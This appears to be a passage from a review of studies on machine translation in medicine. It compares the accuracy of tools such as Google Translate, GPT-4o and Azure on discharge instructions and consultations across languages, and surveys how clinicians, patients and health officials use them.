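Taira and colleagues tested the same service in seven languages in 2019 and early 2020, using 20 common emergency department phrases. Their bilingual volunteers judged that the translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction to take it as needed for pain. In Chinese, Coumadin, a blood thinner, was translated as "soybean". Only two volunteers judged the Armenian translations, and the true rate for that language could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%.

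In May 2023, Rao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Translate on two handouts from a children's urology clinic. For every 100 sentences, ChatGPT made about 4 errors in Spanish, 24 in Vietnamese and 36 in Russian, while Google Translate made about 18, 11 and 42. Rao and colleagues report these figures as percentages of sentences, but they are the number of errors divided by the 132 sentences, so a sentence with two errors counts twice. Some of the errors don't matter to a patient. For example, one translator marked down a Russian version for changing "8 a.m.–5 p.m." to the 24-hour clock.

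In the worst error, ChatGPT replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision handout with an invented one in both Vietnamese and Russian. Dedicated translation systems seldom make this kind of error, and Google Translate did not make it in any language. Seattle Children's Hospital chose Azure AI Translator, a dedicated system, over a language model for the test by Martos and colleagues, partly for fear of such inventions.

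### Later tests of written instructions

Accuracy results depend partly on the source text. Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, used 20 standardised sheets, presumably edited before patients saw them. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, wrote four short sets adapted from real ones. Martos and colleagues used 34 sheets, from 76 to 1,177 words long, that doctors had given to families. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, used 20 texts that doctors had typed for individual children. Real instructions include typing errors and abbreviations that translation software handles poorly, so tests on edited text probably overstate its accuracy.

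In a small test, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that a machine translates as well as a professional. Martos and colleagues therefore decided in advance on a margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale. They accepted the machine translation as no worse only if the whole confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) for its shortfall against the professional translation stayed below 0.2. For meaning in Spanish, the average shortfall was 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.04 to exactly 0.20. The machine translation failed this test, although an ordinary comparison found no significant difference.

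In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) set an equivalence margin of 5 points on a 100-point quality scale. GPT-4o and the professional translators differed by 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.5. Because the whole interval lies inside the margin, Ray and colleagues called the two equivalent. The interval excludes zero, so there was probably a real difference, but one too small to matter by their standard.

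The table also includes *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, which tested patient-specific emergency instructions. The Russian percentages for that test come from *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care.

| Test | Systems | Text and languages | Main results |
|--|--|--|--|
| Brewster and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | 20 standardised children's sheets; Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Haitian Creole | Similar to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. Clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole: ChatGPT 33.3%, Google 23.3%, professionals 8.3% |
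| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Emergency instructions; Spanish, Chinese, Russian | At least 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese. Russian: ChatGPT about 89%, Google about 80% |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | 34 real children's sheets in 148 sections; four languages | Sections with clinically impactful errors, machine and professional: Spanish 7% and 7%, Vietnamese 41% and 14%, Chinese 52% and 20%, Somali 92% and 13% |
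| Ray and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 real children's instructions; Spanish | Equivalent to professionals; 52% of ratings preferred GPT-4o |
| Brewster and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 20 real children's instructions; six languages | Overall quality out of 5, machine and professional: Armenian 2.4 and 3.6, Bengali 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | Four model emergency sheets; Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese, Vietnamese | Average score out of 5: ChatGPT 3.79, Copilot 3.60, Google 3.50 |
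| *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 real emergency instructions; Spanish | Average scores from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5 |

The results for Spanish are the most consistent. All four tests that compared Spanish machine translation with professional translation found the two roughly equal, although Azure's Spanish was less fluent. The tests are not fully independent, since three share authors and all four used instructions for children.

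The Claude test adds evidence from an emergency department. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two certified medical interpreters checked 100 translations, and only one received a substandard score. In that case, one reviewer had objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", which the team later accepted as one of several correct terms. If none of the 100 was unacceptable, the true rate of unacceptable translations is probably below 3%. But the reviewers had no professional translations to score alongside Claude's, so it is unclear how lenient their scores were. In Seattle, professional Spanish translations averaged 4.69 for severity, compared with 5.0 for Claude's.

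Results are much worse for some languages with less digital text. The Haitian Creole percentages fit 60 ratings for each kind of translation, which would mean 20 clinically significant errors for ChatGPT, 14 for Google Translate and five for the professionals. The gap between the two systems could easily be chance, but both were clearly worse than the professionals. GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Raters choosing among its translation, a professional's and a post-edited one preferred GPT-4o's in only 5% of cases for Armenian and 14% for Somali.

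Bengali is an exception. GPT-4o's Bengali translations scored about the same as the professionals', although researchers have usually classed the language as short of digital text. GPT-4o's Chinese translations scored lower than the professionals', as Azure's had, despite the wealth of Chinese text. The amount of text in a language is therefore not enough for a hospital to predict how well a system will do in it.

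Giving a system more text from the hospital does not always help either. Before their test, Martos and colleagues gave Azure approved, professionally translated leaflets, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff then compared the customised and standard versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the customised one only for Vietnamese. The staff compared only two sheets per language, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Microsoft did not offer customisation for Somali, the language where translation most needed improvement.

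### Comparing systems across tests

The Vietnamese results show how hard it is to compare tests. In Seattle, 82% of Azure's Vietnamese sheets contained a clinically impactful error. The translator who checked Vietnamese for Wu and colleagues found nothing potentially harmful in 12 translations, four from each of three systems. Azure may be worse, but the Seattle sheets were also longer, with a median of 243 words, while those of Wu and colleagues had at most 109. Finding no harmful errors in only 12 translations is also weak evidence of safety, since the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

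Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because the same raters score every system on the same text. In these comparisons, language models from GPT-4 onwards mostly do better. Kong and colleagues found ChatGPT generally more accurate than Google Translate, especially in Chinese and Russian. In the test by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 3.75 in Albanian and Google Translate scored 3.19, but the differences in Portuguese and Vietnamese could be due to chance.

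Abbreviations caused many of the problems that the translators described to Wu and colleagues. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English in both Portuguese and Albanian, so patients would not know which doctor to call. ChatGPT left one diagnosis abbreviated but added an explanation. In an Albanian sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, "dates" was mistranslated as "appointments". The translators also objected when a system translated the name of a medicine, because patients in Massachusetts have to find it on a pharmacy shelf by its English name.

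Wu and colleagues report no potentially harmful translations by ChatGPT. Their count for Google Translate and Copilot is unclear, because the summary gives five harmful errors, whereas the results by language list three harmful sheets for each system. Either way, the study used only four source texts, so one more or one fewer harmful translation would change the comparison.

### From one sentence to a whole sheet

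A patient takes home a whole sheet, so a small error rate per sentence can mean a large one per patient. If a fraction p of sentences carries a potentially harmful error, and errors fall independently of each other, the chance that a sheet of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Khoong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 2% of sentences translated into Spanish and 8% of those translated into Chinese. If errors occur independently, a ten-sentence sheet has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one such error in Spanish, and about a 57% chance in Chinese. The sheets in their study averaged six and a half sentences, for which the unrounded rates give about 14% and 41%.

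Independence means that an error in one sentence makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the software mistranslates the name of a drug, it may do so each time the drug comes up, and a doctor who types one sentence badly has probably typed others badly too. Clustering does not change the total number of errors, but packs them into fewer sheets. If m is the average number of harmful sentences in the sheets that have any, then the share of sheets affected is

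n × p ÷ m

If 8% of sentences contain a harmful error and the errors occur independently, 57% of ten-sentence sheets would contain at least one, and those sheets would average about 1.4 harmful sentences each. If the affected sheets had four harmful sentences each, only 20% of sheets would contain an error. At a sentence error rate of 2%, the same change would reduce the share of affected sheets from 18% to 5%.

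The Seattle test offers a check on this, because Martos and colleagues counted errors both by section and by sheet. Their sheets averaged 4.35 sections. The table shows the share of sheets with a clinically impactful error, first as predicted from the section rates using the independence formula, then as found by the raters.

| Language | Machine, predicted | Machine, found | Professional, predicted | Professional, found |
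|--|--|--|--|--|
| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali | almost 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The formula's predictions are too high in all eight cases, though usually not by much. This is partly because errors cluster and partly because the sheets varied in length, and a long sheet with several errors still counts as one bad sheet. In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each had ten bad sections, but the machine's were spread over eight sheets and the professionals' over four. The two look equally safe if we count sections, but the sheet count suggests that twice as many families would have taken home an error from the machine. With numbers this small, that difference could be due to chance.

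Kong and colleagues found potential for harm in at most 6% of instruction sets, far below the 14% and 41% that the 2019 rates imply. Khoong and Fernandez worked on both studies, so the two teams probably judged harm in a similar way. Much of the drop may therefore come from better software, though a different choice of sheets could explain some of it.

A single mistranslation could also reach many families, because 27 of the 34 Seattle sheets consisted of standard blocks of text that doctors insert for many patients.

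### Letters and conversations

In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues had an Australian palliative care specialist write two consultation summaries about fictitious patients, one for a patient and one for another doctor. They translated both into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator and DeepL (which did not then offer Vietnamese). A program scored each translation by its similarity to a professional one.

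BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. All six systems scored lower on the complex Chinese summary (0.24 to 0.27) than on the simple one (0.42 to 0.52). Google Translate scored highest on the complex Arabic summary. Several systems did better on that summary than on the simple Arabic one, which Li and colleagues think may be because longer sentences offer more clues to grammar.

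Like other similarity scores, these give little information about safety, and they penalise a correct translation that uses different words than the reference. The translation company's Arabic version began as an AI draft that a human translator then reviewed, so a system could score well in that comparison simply by resembling the one that wrote the draft. Each score is also based on a single document, and nobody rated the errors for harm.

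Conversations are harder to translate than either kind of summary, because people hesitate, correct themselves and leave sentences unfinished. For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), Chao, Huang and colleagues recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a hospital in Taiwan and translated the Chinese transcripts into Japanese with GPT-4o, Google Translate and UD Talk. UD Talk is a Japanese captioning app whose translations rely mainly on Google's technology. Eight medical interpreters scored the translations for accuracy from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk.

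In one exchange, a relative stumbled over the words for a patient's kidney reading. The Chinese word for "index" begins with the character for "finger", and both Google Translate and UD Talk produced a sentence about the patient's finger and his "kidney index finger". GPT-4o correctly translated the phrase as a measure of kidney function.

The gap between 5 and 2 probably overstates GPT-4o's advantage in a whole consultation. The interpreters scored only 40 of the 2,450 exchanges. An investigator chose these after seeing the output and left out any that all three systems translated identically. GPT-4o also had more context, because its instructions explained who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was. The researchers used transcripts rather than live consultations. They pasted these into GPT-4o and Google Translate, and an assistant read them aloud to UD Talk, so the test leaves out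 most of the difficulty of recognising speech in a noisy clinic.

The interpreters liked the way GPT-4o filled in what speakers had left unsaid, but it can fill in too much. In the kidney exchange, the relative said the patient really could not have any more injections. GPT-4o translated this into Japanese as a statement that they had been told he could not. A doctor might reasonably ask who had told them, and look for advice that another doctor never gave.

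Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) ran the spoken test with the most recent software, reported in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*. In early 2026, they used Google Translate's voice mode to translate 14 passages of doctors' real speech, including "um" and "ah", into six languages. Interpreters translated the same passages. Professional translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician assessed the errors without knowing which version was which. The clinician found clinically important errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and four of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%).

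| Language | App, clinically wrong | Interpreter, clinically wrong |
|--|--|--|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

An instruction to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning." An explanation that the body attacks itself in autoimmune disease became a remark about self-prevention. In Spanish, two of the 14 passages were clinically wrong, which is worse than the results for written sheets would suggest. The passages were long, averaging 79 words, and much messier than a typed instruction.

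The app and the interpreters were not tested in quite the same way. An investigator read the passages aloud to the app, while the interpreters heard the original recordings. One researcher checked the app's translations for errors and another checked the interpreters', so part of the difference may come from how strict each was, although the two had agreed well on a sample of 20. The people who translated the results back into English may also have introduced some of the errors. These problems probably don't explain a sevenfold difference, but they could affect the result for a single language. In Amharic, the interpreter made more wording errors than the app did and nearly as many errors that mattered clinically.

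The interpreters had completed a standard four-week course but were not certified by the national board. Feinberg and colleagues used only one interpreter for each language, so the Amharic result may reflect that person's skill rather than the general quality of Amharic interpreting.

### Raters and professional translations as yardsticks

Raters can score the same translation quite differently. Brewster and colleagues measured this in their 2025 test with 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between translations rather than from the raters. It was between 0.50 and 0.61 for five of the languages, so a good part of any single score depended on who gave it. For Armenian it was 0.77, perhaps because GPT-4o's Armenian was so much worse than the other versions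 that everyone noticed.

Some papers report a more flattering measure of agreement, Cronbach's alpha. Chao and colleagues describe excellent agreement, with an alpha of 0.942 for their eight interpreters and 0.966 for 14 Japanese residents of Taiwan who rated their satisfaction. But alpha measures the reliability of a group's combined score and rises as the group gets bigger. For k raters, the reliability of one rater's scores is α ÷ (k − (k − 1)α), which gives about 0.67 for both groups. That is respectable, but many hospital tests have only one or two raters per language, so their results depend heavily on those people.

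Professional translations are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Raters in Seattle found a clinically impactful error in 59% of the professionals' Chinese sheets. Either professional translation is much less safe than hospitals assume, or the scale counts many errors that would do no harm in practice. The second explanation seems more likely for most of the errors, because the scale's "delays care" level includes errors that a phone call could clear up. If so, the 88% for Azure's Chinese sheets is also inflated, and the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

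When a test finds a system "comparable" to professionals, the result therefore depends on how good those professionals were. In Bengali, GPT-4o matched translations that scored 3.5 out of 5. The same test found that AI translations reviewed by humans can score higher than either. If professionals increasingly start from machine translation, as with the Australian company's AI draft, tests will tend to find professional and machine translations similar.

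### Tests of newer models

Journals publish these tests slowly. Wu and colleagues made their translations in September 2024, and the article appeared in April 2026. Ray and colleagues used GPT-4o in August 2024 and published a year later. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in January 2026, after Anthropic had replaced it. Human ratings of discharge instructions translated by the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find and may not exist yet.

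Anyaegbuna and colleagues came closest to testing recent models on real hospital instructions. They tested four models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, and conclude that such models "reliably preserve medical meaning" in both high-resource and low-resource languages. However, they relied on similarity scores and used formal patient leaflets, which lack the typing errors and unfinished sentences of real discharge sheets.

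Seibold and colleagues also included GPT-5.1 in a side comparison of 51 translation set-ups on their German radiology reports. Its translations came closest to the radiologists' corrected versions, with a BLEU score of 61.5 out of 100. The corrected versions scored 85.8 against each other. They all began as DeepL output, so a good translation in different words would lose points, and it is encouraging that GPT-5.1 still came first. The score doesn't measure how many of GPT-5.1's errors could hurt someone.

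Recent evidence is thin for the languages that older systems translated worst. Jue (2026), an emergency doctor in Seattle, asked her hospital's translators to put machine-translated phrases back into English without seeing the originals. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. She gives no counts and does not name the version of ChatGPT, so her test shows that such errors still happened but not how often.

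Newer models are probably better than the ones in the table, judging by progress since 2019, but any estimate of the improvement in Somali or Haitian Creole would be a guess. A hospital could test the model it plans to buy by repeating the Seattle study with its own instruction sheets, which would be much faster than waiting for published results.

None of these tests tracked patients after they left the hospital. In the UCSF Action Research Center interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong says no studies yet show how machine translation affects the quality of care. She also thinks most tests make the wrong comparison. In one study, only 8% of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it, so the usual alternative to a machine translation is a sheet in English.

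A patient who cannot read "hold the kidney medicine" in English may well keep taking the medicine, which is also what she would do if she followed the mistranslation. But with the English sheet she knows she has not understood, and she may ask someone.

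## How patients, clinicians and officials use machine translation

In a clinic, a nurse or patient must decide whether to use machine translation, often in a hurry and on a phone. Accuracy tests don't cover this decision because they start with a text already chosen for machine translation. Researchers have studied it mainly through interviews and questionnaires, which are good at showing who uses the software and why, but much worse at showing how many errors go undetected, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

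### What clinicians use it for

For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (2022), Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi interviewed 20 clinicians across the United States by video during the pandemic, including eight in family medicine and seven in obstetrics and gynaecology. They recruited clinicians through recommendations from other participants, so the interviews can help explain a habit but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

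The clinicians preferred certified interpreters, and most treated Google Translate as a last resort. One family doctor remembered 6 am ward rounds with patients who spoke rarer languages. After 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter, the team would give up and use the software. Another doctor, unable to find a Russian interpreter on a Sunday, typed a message and showed the patient the screen, and the patient tried to reply the same way.

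Sometimes an interpreter was available but seemed like too much trouble; a kidney specialist said it was not worth calling one for a question or two. Others spoke reasonable Spanish and used Google Translate as a dictionary, to check a medical word before saying it. The paper states that 19 of the 20 did this, but also that only "a handful" had used translation systems at all, so neither figure is reliable.

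Most of the clinicians would not rely on machine translation for consent. They would call an interpreter before a patient agreed to surgery, partly to protect themselves if something went wrong. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate," the kidney specialist said. They considered taking a patient's history low-stakes because it carried less legal risk. But legal risk is a poor guide to medical risk. Willie Ramirez's doctors were taking his history when they misunderstood the word "intoxicado".

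For *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, Vieira (2024) surveyed members of an online panel who are paid to answer questionnaires. He received 2,520 valid replies between February and April 2024. Over 80% came from people in health or social care, and the rest from people in the law, the police and the emergency services. A third of respondents had used raw machine translation at work, most often face to face. Google Translate was by far the most common tool, and ChatGPT also ranked highly.

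The true share may be somewhat higher. In the first, short questionnaire, 998 people (40%) said they had used machine translation for work, but Vieira counted only the 829 who also gave a valid answer to a longer one. He was right to do so, because some people had evidently confused translation software with interpreters they reached through an app. The figure includes anyone who had used the software at work even once. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, a summary of a 2025 meeting in Parliament, reports it as a third of frontline workers using such tools "in their daily work", which the survey does not show.

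The respondents described different uses. A ward sister's patients used their phones to ask what time lunch was. A physiotherapist translated "take a deep breath" and "lift your leg". Pharmacists used the software to explain doses, and a trainee psychologist used it to write letters to patients in Vietnamese and Polish. Twenty-one people mentioned consent unprompted, so the limit the American clinicians described is not universal.

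How easily staff can check that a patient has understood may be a better guide to safe use of machine translation than how medical the conversation sounds. A physiotherapist can see at once whether the patient lifts a leg, but a pharmacist will not be there when the patient takes the tablets. Ease of checking is hard to predict, though, because a conversation can change direction, as when a receptionist confirming an appointment hears about chest pain.

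The dataset *AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (2026) describes a later, smaller set of interviews, held in November and December 2024 with 18 social workers in child protection, adult services and mental health. Many had never received advice from a manager about machine translation, and some seemed uneasy about admitting that they used it. Others avoided it because a court might later examine what they had told a family. Some used it to check interpreters they did not trust, which is risky because the software may be wrong when the two disagree.

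### How often hospital staff and family doctors use it

Most staff surveyed at Leiden's university hospital in the Netherlands had used machine translation at work, but few used it regularly. Valdez, van Heeswijk and Warren (2025), in *Machine translation at the hospital*, questioned 84 staff, mostly doctors, between November 2024 and March 2025. About 87% had used Google Translate at the hospital, 13% ChatGPT and 12% DeepL. In the year before the survey, the largest group (42%) had used such tools with patients only two or three times, fewer than 10% had used them every week, and nobody had used them daily. Language barriers were much more frequent, and 40% of staff met one at least weekly.

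All the staff surveyed had tried English or another shared language, 96% had relied on the patient's relatives or friends, 85% had used translation tools and 74% had called an interpreter. The survey did not measure how often they used each method, so the 74% could include people who had called an interpreter only once.

Nearly two-thirds of the staff said machine translation should not be used to deliver bad news, but seven had used Google Translate to do so. They were not asked why, but a relative who speaks both languages is hardly a better choice for telling a patient that they are dying.

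Just over two-thirds of respondents said they had gone along with it when a patient started using a translation tool. Half had used a patient's phone, and 63% had used their own. A hospital that banned its staff from using Google Translate would therefore still have patients using translation tools on their own phones. Only three of the 84 respondents knew of formal guidelines, and most of the others thought there were none or did not know.

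Family doctors seem to use the software widely too, but there is little evidence on its safety. In *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, Cronin, Kelly and colleagues (2025) looked for studies published since July 2017 on AI in live consultations with refugees and migrants. They screened 220 articles and found five that qualified, with a total of 51 clinicians and 35 migrants. One was the American interview study. Two others discussed chatbots that were not yet being used in such consultations.

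Cronin and colleagues note that none of the five studies was specifically about general practice, although the American study, which included eight family doctors, comes close. They also cite a separate 2023 study in Ireland, in which 61% of participating GPs used Google Translate with patients who had limited English. That figure does not show how often they used it or for what.

The review found no evidence that anyone had tested Google Translate for patient safety in live medical conversations, but its search ended in October 2024, before Feinberg and colleagues tested the voice app. Cronin and colleagues recommend that doctors stop using tools not designed or validated for medical interpreting. Their caution is reasonable, but all five studies in the review were qualitative, and none compared patient outcomes with and without the software. The review therefore cannot show whether stopping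 would make patients safer when no interpreter is available.

### Satisfied users and unnoticed errors

Staff who use machine translation are mostly happy with it. In Leiden, 71 of the 81 people who answered the question agreed that the tools had let them achieve what they wanted, and 79% of all respondents had never felt that the tools threatened a patient's health. Nobody rated the risk as high. Vieira's respondents were also highly satisfied and confident, although their workplace training seldom mentioned machine translation. None described a death or similar disaster.

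This is weak evidence of accuracy. Almost all the Leiden staff were comfortable in English, but only three spoke Spanish, and Russian, Turkish and Mandarin had one speaker each. Staff could judge whether a conversation had gone smoothly, but they could seldom check whether the translation the patient read matched what they had typed. Taylor-Stilgoe's pilot showed that even people looking for mistakes can miss them.

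To help patients understand and to check that they had, the American clinicians avoided jargon, drew pictures, watched faces and asked patients to explain the plan in their own words, a method called teach-back. One doctor who could not find a Marshallese interpreter mimed her instructions and had the patient mime them back. An obstetrician grew suspicious if a patient did not react to sad news, or if an interpreter spoke for two minutes after she had said one short sentence.

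Several of these checks were developed for human interpreters and work less well with software. A neural system's translation is not usually suspiciously long, and its mistakes are often as short and fluent as correct translations. Teach-back, in which the patient repeats the instructions, also has to go through the software. Suppose a doctor says "hold your tablets", meaning stop taking them, and the software chooses a Spanish verb that means "keep up". The patient might repeat that verb, and the software could translate it back as "hold". The doctor would then hear the right answer from a patient who was about to keep taking the tablets. Asking "So will you take one tomorrow morning?" would be safer.

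Many patients also say they understand when they don't. The clinicians had met patients who told the doctor that everything was clear and then told the nurse that it wasn't. Some were trying to save the doctor's time. English speakers do this too, but patients who have to type their questions into a phone have even more reason to do it.

Someone who reads both languages often finds errors that the users missed. A British mental health advocate had given patients written information from Google Translate and learned only from an interpreter that it was almost unintelligible. In 2019, researchers at the Olive View-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles examined Spanish discharge instructions that staff had written on the spot in ordinary practice, unlike the translations in the accuracy tests. Three-quarters contained obvious translation errors, mostly from machine translation. That figure is now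 old, and it includes obvious errors whether or not they were dangerous. One patient's instructions read, in Spanish, "your United States is normal", because the software had mistranslated "US", short for ultrasound. This error probably confused the patient but did no harm.

### What patients use it for

Patients often use machine translation before and after seeing a doctor. *Migrant communities living in the Netherlands and their use of MT* (Valdez, Guerberof Arenas and Ligtenberg, 2023) surveyed 201 people between April and December 2022. This table shows how often they reported using machine translation in six situations.

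| Situation | Answers reporting machine translation | Most common method |
|--|--|--|
| Reading health letters | 70% | Phone camera |
| Buying medication | 57% | Phone camera |
| Medical appointment | 47% | Typing |
| Emergency room | 31% | Phone camera |
| Vaccination centre | 26% | Phone camera |
| Telephone call | 26% | Preparing beforehand |

The percentages seem to be shares of answers, not of people. Respondents could tick several options, so someone who both typed and used the camera would count twice. More than a third of the answers about emergencies were "not applicable", which lowers the emergency figure. Among the remaining answers, nearly half reported using machine translation.

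The respondents were not typical of migrants in the Netherlands. About two-thirds spoke Portuguese, Italian or Spanish as a first language, and more than a third had a master's degree. Most of those with jobs used English at work, so many could speak English to a doctor. Tigrinya speakers who knew neither Dutch nor English would have fewer choices and worse translations. The researchers had the questionnaire translated into Tigrinya, but Tigrinya speakers made up at most a tiny share of respondents.

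About four in five respondents were satisfied with machine translation in daily life, and beginners in Dutch were more satisfied than advanced speakers. The researchers suggest that the software matters more to people who have not mastered the language. That is surely part of the explanation, but advanced speakers can also see more of the mistakes. A beginner who photographs a letter cannot check the translation against the Dutch, so the people who depend most on machine translation are the least able to notice its mistakes.

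Of the 117 answers to a question about problems in health settings, 51 mentioned inaccurate translations and 10 mentioned a lack of trust. One Spanish speaker wrote that she was always pleased with Google's translations but never completely sure that a person would have translated the text the same way. Eleven people preferred to translate from Dutch into English rather than into their own language. This could well give a better translation, since English has the most training text, but it would only help people who read English well.

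Patients also ask other people for help. For *Google Translate is our best friend here*, researchers interviewed migrants about an imaginary newcomer to the Netherlands who receives a letter inviting them to be vaccinated. Machine translation was often the first solution they mentioned, but they combined it with English and with help from people in their community, who could translate the letter or check the software's output. A friend who reads Dutch may well notice a missing "not" but could easily miss a wrong drug name if they know little medicine.

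Some people may choose software because they do not want another person involved. Pym and colleagues base this argument partly on an earlier survey of Russian speakers around Tarragona and Salou, on the Catalan coast, and report that 78% of 50 respondents used machine translation. Ayvazyan's *Mediation choice in immigrant communities*, which originally presented the survey, gives the figure as 76% of 51. Both percentages fit 39 users, so the later article probably left out one person who did not answer.

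The survey asked about life in general, including whether people used Google Translate or another online service. The purposes they gave included studying, communication and official information, but health was not a separate category. The project ended in 2018, when Google's neural system was still new. The survey is good evidence that machine translation was already an everyday tool for these migrants, but it does not show that 78% of them used it with a doctor.

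The evidence on their motives is weaker still. Pym and colleagues mention only "occasional comments" about using machine translation to check human mediators who were not entirely trusted. Their point about confidentiality is based mainly on asylum seekers, some of whom had a good reason to prefer machine translation because they came from countries where an official or an interpreter might report what they said. In the Dutch survey, though, privacy ranked last of five features. About 61% of respondents rated it very or extremely important, compared with roughly 80% or more for accuracy, speed, ease of use and price.

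Privacy concerns can still affect an individual patient's care. One of the American doctors had diagnosed HIV in a pregnant Russian speaker, who refused an interpreter because she did not want anyone else to know. During the birth, the doctor could not explain that she was giving the mother antiretroviral drugs, or that the baby would need them too. Translation software might have helped, although the doctor does not mention trying it, but it would not have guaranteed secrecy. Vieira found that staff often opened free tools in a browser on their own devices, which can expose what they type.

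### Officials and outbreak monitoring

Health officials use machine translation to publish information, as in Virginia and Catalonia, and to read foreign reports. Some early use came from a lack of money. Vieira and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of health departments in the north-western United States, in which 70.6% of departments had no translation budget and 30.6% of staff had used machine translation. In a follow-up study of 34 health professionals, just over half had used machine translation, but only about half of those had used it for work.

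Outbreak monitoring is a more specialised use. Canada's government runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which it developed with the World Health Organization (WHO) in the late 1990s. Its software searches news from around the world for signs of an outbreak and roughly translates what it finds, and analysts decide which reports deserve attention. The translation only has to convey the gist, such as an unusual number of pneumonia cases in a particular city. A wrong translation wastes some of an analyst's time, but the analyst might not know that the report exists without one.

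GPHIN's best-known success also shows the effect of missing translation. On 27 November 2002, it picked up Chinese reports of a flu outbreak in China, which turned out to be an early sign of SARS, and passed them to the WHO. The network could already search in Chinese, but it presented results only in English and French, and an English report did not appear until 21 January 2003, 55 days later.

An earlier English version might have changed little. The WHO had understood enough to be concerned and asked China about the outbreak in December, but Chinese authorities did not officially report it to the WHO until February. The case shows that automatic searching can find a report long before most of the people who need it can read it, but it is not an example of a mistranslation causing a delay.

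The first widely read English alert about COVID-19 included a machine translation. ProMED, a service run by infectious-disease specialists, sends outbreak reports to subscribers around the world. An editor there learned that people in China were discussing a pneumonia outbreak on social media. On 30 December 2019, ProMED published a request for more information, along with a machine-translated Chinese news report about an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authorities.

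The machine translation of the notice was clumsy. It rendered the Chinese term for an official paper with a red letterhead literally, as "red-headed document", and gave the responsible office as the "Medical Administration and Medical Administration". But readers could still learn the important facts, that patients in Wuhan had pneumonia and that the cause was unknown, and ask colleagues in China about them.

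Translation software probably saved hours rather than weeks in this case. A person had first noticed the discussion, and on 31 December the WHO's office in China found a public statement on the Wuhan authorities' website. The more serious delay came earlier, when patients were already in hospital but the outside world had no report to translate.

No health authority is widely known to have closed a border, issued a false warning or changed treatment because software mistranslated a foreign report. Analysts normally try to confirm an alarming report before anyone acts on it, which should catch many errors. A mistranslation that made a serious outbreak look like ordinary flu would be much harder to discover, because an analyst might discard the report and nobody would have a reason to read the original.

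### When the alternative is a relative or nothing

The best argument for using machine translation is that many patients would otherwise have only an untrained relative, a page written in English or no help at all. Leiden University (2023) quotes Valdez as saying that it is sometimes the only option migrants have. Doctors have made the same point for years. Vieira and colleagues describe a report from Portugal in which a hospital, having nothing more suitable, used machine translation to help treat a Ukrainian speaker with psychotic episodes, and the treatment succeeded.

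The surveys support this argument. Almost all the Leiden staff relied on relatives and friends to translate, and they can make serious mistakes. One daughter in California mistranslated her mother's instructions for surgery. Relatives and friends may also leave things out to spare a patient's feelings. Patients often lack written help in their language too, which is why Khoong thinks most accuracy tests make the wrong comparison.

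Mehandru and colleagues argue that, when the stakes are high, no translation is often better than a wrong one. That depends on what the patient will do next. A patient at home with an English sheet she cannot read at least knows that she needs help. But a patient in pain needs an answer at once, and a nurse who points while asking "Does it hurt here?" through machine translation can usually tell whether the question made sense.

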